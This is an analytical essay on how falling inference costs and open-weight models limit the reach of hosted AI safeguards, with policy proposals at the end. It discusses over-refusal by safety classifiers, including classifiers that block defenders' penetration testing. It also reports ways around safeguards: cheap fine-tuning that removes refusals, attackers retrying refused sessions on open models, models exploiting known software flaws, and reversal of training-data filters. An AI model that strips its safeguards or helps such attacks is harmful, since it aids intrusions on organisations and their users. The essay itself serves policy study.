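Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Over three years, that cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. For a given score, the decline slows from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason is that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

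In an older study, with data up to early 2025, Epoch AI found that inference costs fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability measured, and doubted that the fastest falls would last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Its estimate is lower partly because it counts all the tokens a model needs to finish a benchmark, and reasoning models need many.

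Economists who study average prices find slower falls. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found a decline of about 40% a year. All of that decline came from companies releasing better models at similar prices, and the adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026.

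*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) also attributes the fall in quality-adjusted prices to new models rather than price cuts, but estimates the fall at about 70% a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

The table converts these rates into what $100 of use would cost a year later.

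| What the customer holds constant | Cost a year later | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score, always using the cheapest model that reaches it | $8 | Roodman and Bye |
| A benchmark score, using models with the best price for their performance | $10 to $20 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Quality, across models on OpenRouter | $30 | Zhang and colleagues |
| The price tier, for economy models | $53 | Du |
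| Quality, across list prices | $60 | Zhu |
| The model itself | $93 | Zhu |

Most of the saving goes to customers who keep switching models. People who use a free chatbot don't choose the model, but they may benefit when the provider can afford to give them a better one.

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils Lehr points out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may come from this subsidy. If it ended, hosted prices could rise, while a model already running on someone's laptop would cost the same to run.

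### Cheaper hosting binds more people

When hosted models get cheaper, more people use them and come under the providers' rules. Suppose 40 of the 100 people in a village use hosted models, and five of those 40 could afford to run a good enough substitute at home. A year later, 60 people use hosted models, and 12 of them could afford to run a substitute. The share of users who could leave has risen from 12.5% to 20%, but the number who couldn't has also risen, from 35 to 48.

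Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. Lower prices can explain only part of that growth, since several popular chatbots were already free.

Cheaper hosting also gives people less reason to buy a machine. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because leading models keep getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is a good argument about customers who compare costs. If the price of a hosted model fell from $10 to $1 per million tokens, the $131 a month that a DGX Spark costs would buy 131 million tokens, over three times as many as the Spark could generate in a month with a dense 32-billion-parameter model.

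The argument is weaker for people who want to leave a provider because a safeguard blocks their work. They may be willing to pay more, and they can also use a third-party host, whose costs fall for many of the same reasons.

### How fast a fixed ability shrinks

The cost of running a model with a given ability at home depends mainly on how small such a model can be. Data from Epoch AI's older study include some examples. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 beat that score in July 2023 with 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 scored 64% in September 2024 with 3 billion. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond seven months after GPT-4o came out. Developers may tune small models to such tests, so the size needed for a given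 ability is probably falling somewhat more slowly than these scores suggest.

Research on algorithmic efficiency points to a similar rate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on one capability scale and compared their positions with the computing power used to train them. They estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but this is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold.

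That figure is for training and doesn't directly give the size of the finished model. But Gundlach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a model's parameters grow with the square root of its training computation. By that rule, a sixfold saving in training would allow a model smaller by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. They also estimate from the prices of open-weight models that better algorithms make inference about three times as efficient each year. As a rough assumption, then, it is reasonable to say that the memory needed for a given ability halves each year.

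Developers can make models smaller still by spending more on training. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models used 20 times more data per parameter than a well-known formula for efficient training recommends. The developer pays for the extra training once, and everyone who runs the model afterwards needs less memory.

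Very small models may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Distillation can pass some of these gains on to small models.

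Mixture-of-experts models are also part of the reason hosted prices fall faster than the cost of home machines. They save a host money on every answer, but a home user still has to buy enough memory for the whole model.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If better methods matter more than bigger training runs, a competitor that discovers or copies those methods could match an ability without a huge data centre and then publish the weights. But the leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important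 resource for AI research.

### A simple model of reach

Let K(c, t) be the cost of running ability c locally at time t, and let F(K) be the share of people who can pay that cost. A safeguard's reach is the share of people it applies to. People who are bound by choice could leave whenever a safeguard got in their way, so this calculation leaves them out. Then:

reach over ability c at time t ≤ 1 − F(K(c, t))

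If 20% of people can afford to run a model with the restricted ability themselves, the safeguard reaches at most 80% of people. If another 30% could pay a third-party host for the same ability, the limit would fall to 50%. Actual reach is lower still because some of the remaining people are offline or live in countries that the provider excludes.

When no open-weight model has an ability, nobody can get that ability by running a model locally. K is then effectively infinite, F is zero and the limit is 100%, excluding people the provider has exempted.

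For a machine built to run models, much of K is the cost of memory:

memory cost = gigabytes needed × price per gigabyte

Suppose running a model with a certain ability takes 64 GB of memory, which costs $640 at $10 per gigabyte. A year later, better models need only half as much memory for the same ability, but the price of memory has risen by 70%, to $17 per gigabyte. The 32 GB now needed costs $544, only 15% less than before. The table's figures for the share of people who can pay are invented.

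| | Memory needed | Price per GB | Cost | Share who can pay | Limit on reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 64 GB | $10 | $640 | 20% | 80% |
| A year later, memory price unchanged | 32 GB | $10 | $320 | 35% | 65% |
| A year later, memory price up 70% | 32 GB | $17 | $544 | 23% | 77% |

With a stable memory price, 15 more people in every 100 could have left. With the higher price, only three more could.

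Something close to this happened in 2026, when Framework's 128 GB desktop cost 73% more than when it was announced. The effect was even stronger for Framework's laptop memory. After the July price increase, a 32 GB module cost $800, so a buyer who had waited for an AI model half the size would have paid only 6% less than a 64 GB module had cost before the increase.

A single 70% rise in memory prices delays the trend without ending it. If the memory needed halves every year, the rise cancels about nine months of progress, because 2 to the power of 0.77 is 1.7. If prices then stayed flat, the cost of the memory needed would halve each year. They may not stay flat, since IDC expects no relief from the shortage until the second half of 2028. The screen, battery and other parts of a laptop or phone also set a minimum price that better models can't reduce.

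The shortage matters much less to people who already own a suitable machine, because their cost falls to almost nothing once a good enough model fits on it. The owner of a 24 GB gaming card could start using Qwen 3.8 27B in August 2026 for the price of the download, while someone saving for a first laptop saw prices rise. Local inference became more useful in 2026, but mainly for people who already had the hardware. The people whom higher prices kept on hosted models were mostly those who could barely have afforded a machine at stable prices, because the poorest couldn't have bought one either way.

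### Why the best models stay out of reach

The model needed for a fixed ability is shrinking, but the best open-weight models keep growing. DeepSeek's R1, a leading open-weight model in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Kimi K3, released 18 months later, has 2.8 trillion, about four times as many. If memory also costs 70% more per gigabyte, the memory needed to hold K3 costs about seven times as much as R1's did.

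This growth affects hosts less than households, because hosts can spread the cost of a large server over many customers. Someone who can pay a host may therefore be able to use each new open-weight model soon after its release, while someone who needs to run it at home falls further behind.

Developers can also withhold the weights of their best models. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, which gives companies a strong reason to charge for access instead of giving the models away. In 2025, Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen3 models but offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only on its servers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote the same year that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

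If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, local users and third-party hosts would lose their supply of new models. The limit on safeguards' reach would then stay near 100% for new abilities, but it would not return to 100% for older ones because people could keep running models they had already downloaded.

Agents increase demand for computing power because they read and write far more tokens than a chatbot that answers single questions. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Coding and general-purpose agents now dominate its largest applications.

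A home machine may have enough memory for a model and still be too slow to use it as an agent. A job that requires generating 500,000 tokens would take more than nine hours on a desktop that generates 15 tokens a second. With Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, the same desktop could in theory finish in about 50 minutes, but the smaller number of active parameters may lead to more mistakes and retries.

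Longer reasoning can also cancel out lower prices on hosted models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because people were testing larger models that reason for longer. If the price per token fell by 40% and a task took ten times as many tokens, the bill would be six times as high. Some people might then have to use a weaker hosted model.

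Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that data centres' capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Someone who runs models on a three-year-old gaming card doesn't benefit from that improvement.

The effect of cheaper local inference depends on whether people need the newest model. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly OpenRouter customers abandon a leading model after its launch. In programming, the model's share of tokens halves in about nine weeks. In role-play it takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline at all. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch easily, so other people probably move more slowly. But the differences between uses suggest that translators can settle for a fixed level of ability, while many programmers want the best model available. Cheaper local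 inference could therefore let translators leave hosted models permanently, though local models may always be a few months behind what programmers need.

### Which abilities have already left

Owners of the best gaming graphics cards may be able to run models with new frontier abilities after about a year, at least as measured by benchmarks. But those cards cost about $2,000 before the rest of the PC, and most people don't own one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) therefore made too strong a claim for home use when it concluded that any new frontier ability would probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". It based this on models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, and added that models for personal computers are accessible to billions of people.

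The table gives a rough picture for late 2026, based on the earlier comparisons of local and hosted models.

| Ability | Who can leave the original provider |
|---|---|
| Everyday questions, letters and summaries in English | Owners of a good laptop, and customers of third-party hosts |
| Routine code that a programmer checks | Owners of a 24 GB gaming card, and customers of third-party hosts |
| Whole coding tasks at the level of Claude Opus 4.8 | Organisations with a large server, and customers of third-party hosts |
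| Difficult questions in Yoruba | Perhaps customers of third-party hosts, but hardly anyone with a home machine |
| Work that requires the best closed model | Nobody |

In cybersecurity, some abilities that providers try hard to restrict are already available outside their hosted models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. This is possible because Firefox's developers publish their code, including fixes that haven't yet reached users. GLM-5.3 succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block this kind of work on Fable 5, but they have no effect on GLM-5.3.

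For an attacker who can run GLM-5.3, or find a host that allows such work, the main obstacles may be skill and the attack's $1,000 cost. If that cost fell by 40% a year, the rate Zhu found for list prices, the attack would cost $600 after one year. At the average rate Roodman and Bye found for benchmark scores, it would cost $77.

If developers filter hazardous biology out of the training data, a good science model could become cheaper to run at home without giving people the knowledge to make a pathogen. But the evidence on such filtering is mixed, and one capable developer that doesn't filter its data is enough to make that knowledge available.

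## Whether safeguards with partial reach reduce harm, and what would change who is bound

Hosted safeguards have no effect on an attacker who runs an open-weight model, so critics object that they burden honest people and stop few criminals. The objection has three premises:

1. Determined or well-funded wrongdoers can leave the provider.
2. They can do about as much harm with the model they switch to.
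3. The people who stay are nearly all harmless, and they bear the cost of false positives.

The first premise is true. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and people with some skill can remove a downloaded model's refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples). Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which ten examples were enough and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. The researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, so hosted models can have the same weakness.

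The third premise is also largely true, since most blocked requests are harmless when harmful ones are rare. The second premise is the weakest because it depends on the kind of harm and on how far open models trail hosted ones at the time.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost none if thousands of videos show the same thing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about biology. A model that has to look up a dangerous fact on the web gives its user little extra help, because the user could have searched for it themselves.

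The benefit of a safeguard also depends on what else is available:

harm prevented = harmful attempts × share blocked × share of those blocked who don't succeed elsewhere × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 people try to use a hosted model for an attack, and its classifier blocks 900 of them. If no other model has the ability they need, the classifier prevents 900 attacks. If 80% of the blocked attackers can carry out their attacks with an open-weight model instead, it prevents only 180.

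The burden on honest users stays the same. In the earlier example, a stricter setting blocked 1,000 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one. If 80% of the people behind those harmful requests succeed elsewhere, the setting blocks 5,000 harmless requests for each harm it prevents. The objection gets stronger as open models catch up. It remains weak for rare disasters, because stopping even one in five people who want to start a pandemic could justify blocking many harmless requests.

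Assessing the marginal risk of one release at a time can mislead people about the cumulative risk. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the number of successful attacks by 5%. Every developer can truthfully claim to have added little, but after 14 releases the number of successful attacks has nearly doubled.

### What attackers used in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers combined software originally designed for testing an organisation's own defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers presumably sell access to hosted models without the provider's consent. The software directs a model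 to look for flaws in everything the target has connected to the internet, and to try exploiting them in quick succession.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that many attackers use older open models, such as DeepSeek's, whose refusals are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, they can start a new session and try again. In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, it had found and exploited a flaw that let it inject commands into a database.

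*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited and thought AI tools gave typical attackers no new capability. But the tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They add almost no marginal risk if that means new kinds of attack, but a good deal if it means more attacks, because an attacker who can cheaply check every system a company owns is more likely to find the one the company forgot to update.

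### Four replies to the objection

One reply from defenders of hosted safeguards is that the most dangerous abilities appear in hosted models before open-weight ones. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. It was competitive with hosted models released about two months earlier on structured cybersecurity tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. This is a good reason to restrict new abilities in hosted models, but it has little bearing on the attacks that the NCSC described, because older models were good enough to attack known weaknesses.

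A second reply is that delay gives defenders time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC described such a rise in November, which suggests that defenders had only a few months. Some defenders used such time well. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government report, describes a month in which AI models searched for weaknesses in nine government organisations. The tokens cost £13,000, and the organisations fixed every critical weakness.

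Many others hadn't fixed flaws they could have known about, and the NCSC believes good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. Extra months do little for a small clinic with nobody to install the updates. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Hosted safeguards can worsen this imbalance, because Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing even when a defender requests it.

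The third reply is that many wrongdoers are opportunists who will give up if a chatbot refuses. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* summarises an earlier NCSC forecast that only "highly capable state actors" could build their own AI models for attacks, and that everyone else would use off-the-shelf ones. But off-the-shelf models now include open-weight ones, and free software automates much of the skilled work of using them. The attacker in the Argentine case gave only rudimentary instructions. At least in cybercrime, then, opportunists can switch to an open-weight model more easily than this reply assumes. A refusal probably still matters more to someone who asks a chatbot in a moment of anger how to poison a neighbour.

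The last reply is that monitoring gives providers evidence. Attackers who buy resold access to a hosted model mainly avoid the identity checks. Their requests still reach the provider's servers, where its classifiers apply and its staff can look for patterns across accounts. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine leaves the provider no evidence, though the victim may notice the attack. The NCSC finds these tools noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Neither Johnson nor Martin reports how many attackers used open models rather than resellers, so it is unclear how many of these attacks a provider could have seen.

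The objection is mostly right about routine break-ins, but when no open model has an ability, hosted safeguards can prevent serious harm until one catches up. Providers therefore have a reason to loosen classifiers as particular abilities spread, as Anthropic did when it let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code.

### How current law treats open weights and hosts

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks, but may still publish the weights. Developers of open models that don't pose systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation that closed developers must provide.

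Ansari points out that the EU threshold covers training but not inference. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes notes that removing its refusals takes far too little computing power to count as significant.

EU liability law could matter more to hosts. Under a revised directive that covers products sold after 9 December 2026, companies can be liable for harm from defective software even if they weren't at fault. According to Gomes, the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity but covers commercial offerings. A company that sells access to an open model could therefore be liable, while a volunteer who publishes a modified copy probably wouldn't be.

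In the US, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, according to Kaplan, its chief science officer. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, whether or not they release weights. As of early December 2026, no federal law generally prohibits publishing a model's weights or requires hosts to add classifiers to open models. US export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can download, so an order like the one that cut off Fable 5 in June would be hard to apply to published weights.

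### What each proposal would change

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to reduce the harm that safeguards don't prevent or the burden they impose. The proposals differ in whom they would restrict.

| Proposal | Newly bound | Freed | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More precise classifiers | Nobody | Users whose harmless requests look suspicious | Providers |
| Trusted access through local partners | Nobody | Professionals without a well-known employer | Providers and partners |
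| Public or subsidised computing | People who move from unmonitored tools to the public service | People who can't afford to leave a provider | Taxpayers or donors |
| Duties on third-party hosts | The hosts' customers | Nobody | Hosts, and then their customers |
| Filtered training data | Everyone who uses the model, unless someone retrains it | Perhaps users of hosted models, if providers relax their classifiers | Developers, and researchers who need the missing knowledge |
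| Limits on releasing weights | Future local users and hosts' customers | Nobody | Those users, and developers of open models |
| Controls in chips | Owners of new AI chips | Perhaps buyers in countries that face export controls | Chip makers and their customers |

### Better classifiers and wider trusted access

More precise classifiers are the least controversial option, and Anthropic's changes to Fable 5 show that they can avoid flagging many harmless requests. But even a classifier that understood every request perfectly couldn't always tell a security consultant from a thief, because both may make the same request. To distinguish them, the provider has to know something about the person asking.

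Local partners could supply that information for people like the consultant in Lagos, who has no famous employer to do so. But a partner could sell approvals or favour its friends, so the provider would have to audit it. Neither classifiers nor trusted access would affect attackers who have already left hosted models.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes that a provider could offer the public a model trained without dangerous material and give trusted users the full version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which the provider keeps the sensitive knowledge in a database that the model can consult only for trusted users. Both designs could reduce the need to judge each request by its wording, but people without approval could not get this knowledge from the model even for harmless purposes.

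### Public computing and duties on hosts

Governments could give poorer users an alternative to commercial providers by paying for shared computers, but few countries have suitable ones. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that companies rent out) in only 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions with graphics processors. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

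Gomes argues that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where someone can audit it, although people who want to avoid oversight would still avoid it. The student in Dhaka might be able to use a large open model through a university for a few dollars a month, or nothing, and would then be bound by the university's rules instead of a foreign company's. That could be an improvement, but a government that runs such a service could also censor it or read people's questions.

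Third-party hosts are a more obvious target for regulation because they are companies with known addresses. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to require companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development to verify their customers, as banks do. Heim and colleagues also propose that these companies keep records and help enforce rules. Extending these requirements to inference would be harder because a host receives huge numbers of small, often automated requests instead of a few large training contracts. Monitoring those requests would also intrude more on privacy, because people's questions reveal more about them than records of computing time do.

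If every host had to check documents and run strict classifiers, the argument that safeguards bind the poor would become more accurate. Someone with $5 can currently use a host to avoid a provider's rules without buying a machine. Rules for hosts would bind that person again, but would not affect someone running a model on a $3,449 desktop. Customers could still use hosts in countries without such rules, so the rules would work well only if many governments adopted them.

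### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Filtering a model's training data can restrict even people who run the model themselves, because the weights lack the filtered knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon from the pretraining data would leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge.

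They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One learned from unfiltered text. For the others, software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. The strictest filter discarded all the rest, while a milder one used a classifier to keep some harmless ones in the final stage of training. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

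O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models' background knowledge related to biological weapons. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the options together. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not drop.

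Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models in which the researchers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons also undid the suppression but had no effect on the filtered models.

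The filter failed when the prompt contained the missing facts. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant paper well when given its summary. Adding suppression after training helped, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing this filter, despite its resistance to 10,000 steps, would take less than $100 of computing for someone with the skill and a suitable set of texts. They also tested filtering on protein models, which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. Models trained without viral proteins did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the difference grew with model size. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance for about $80 at most.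 In the largest model, filtering greatly weakened predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly affected those about the family that includes influenza.

A stronger form of data filtering may be possible. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and, at regular intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text. A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from about 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in this one.

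That is still very little work for an attacker. One data-centre processor could do this fine-tuning in under a minute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Nobody has shown how much the method would add in a model as large as Kimi K3, where the fine-tuning and the search for suitable text would be harder.

Filtering a model's training data would at first restrict the student with a phone, the developer with a gaming PC and the hospital with a server equally. But one skilled person could retrain the model and publish the result for anyone to download. Filtering therefore does most to stop people who can't find a retrained copy or the missing facts, and they may include many opportunists but few well-funded groups. It would also hinder honest researchers such as virologists, who could give the model papers to read but would still have a less knowledgeable assistant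 than colleagues in unfiltered fields.

### Limits on releasing weights

Some researchers would keep the most capable models' weights private. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accept that openness has usually benefited software and AI, but argue that the risks of some future models may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They say developers should not publish such models, at least at first, partly because nobody can recall the copies if a danger is discovered later. Developers could instead give outside researchers supervised access. Maiwald and colleagues add that robust safeguards for open-weight models remain an unsolved problem. Without them, open models may keep giving people access to frontier abilities within months.

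Gomes holds nearly the opposite view. The "open-weight paradox" is that closing access to models may make the world less safe by moving their use to places where nobody can see it. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI through informal channels, poorer countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some demand to move to providers outside Western regulation.

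As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of export-controlled NVIDIA processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Another example is the US attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which failed because people can easily copy code. These cases concern chips and encryption, so they support the claim about model weights only by analogy. The encryption case also fits public weights better than unreleased ones, which nobody can copy without stealing.

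The stronger practical problem is that the leading open-weight models come from China. If only the US or the EU restricted releases, attackers could keep using new Chinese models, while American and European developers of open models would lose customers. An agreement that included China would hinder attackers more, but it would leave hospitals and universities in poorer countries with ageing models while large firms could negotiate access to the newest ones.

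Gomes concedes that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme abilities, and Seger and colleagues want to preserve openness where it is safe. They disagree mainly about how dangerous a model must be before withholding it does more good than harm, and the answer depends on the model's marginal risk.

### Controls in chips and in the software for local inference

Gomes would rather put controls in hardware, which people can't copy. In a proposed design called FlexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure protects a second processor that checks whether the chip's owner is following agreed rules. Under the rules Gomes suggests starting with, chips would keep signed records of large training runs, allow the most capable models to run only on approved machines, and check in periodically with a licensing body. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its capabilities.

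These rules would mainly affect new data-centre chips. A hospital with a new server might need outside permission to run a leading open model, while the developer with a gaming PC would probably notice nothing. Older chips would remain in use for years. A government could abuse the controls to spy on lawful work or shut it down, and even allied countries might refuse to buy chips that someone abroad can switch off. Gomes therefore wants several parties to approve any restriction, independent auditors to check the records, and the rules to expire unless governments renew them. Governments could relax export controls on chips with the safeguards, which might help buyers in poorer countries.

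People who run models at home already depend on a few organisations, even without controls in their chips. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* examined 7,681 changes to llama.cpp between March 2023 and March 2026. It concludes that the program lets more people run models, but control has shifted to the companies that make the hardware, distribute the models and maintain the software. In February 2026 the program's founding team joined Hugging Face, so the company that runs the main site for downloading models also employs the program's core maintainers.

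Hardware makers have influence too. By 2026, NVIDIA accounted for about half the changes to a part of llama.cpp that should work with any maker's graphics processors, and some of its additions work only on NVIDIA processors. Companies that develop models contributed much less, and the typical developer contributed nothing to the code that runs its own models.

A government that wanted to restrict local inference could pressure Hugging Face or llama.cpp's maintainers. This would probably stop fewer skilled users than casual ones, because anyone can legally copy the code and continue developing it.

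*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* recommends making local users less dependent on companies such as Hugging Face and NVIDIA. The US Federal Trade Commission could investigate how far the software for running models locally relies on Hugging Face's formats and default settings. Developers of large open models could be required to show that their models run on at least one system other than NVIDIA's. Public money could pay for maintaining the software. Developers and taxpayers would bear the cost, and the main beneficiaries would be people who want to run a model on whatever computer they already own.
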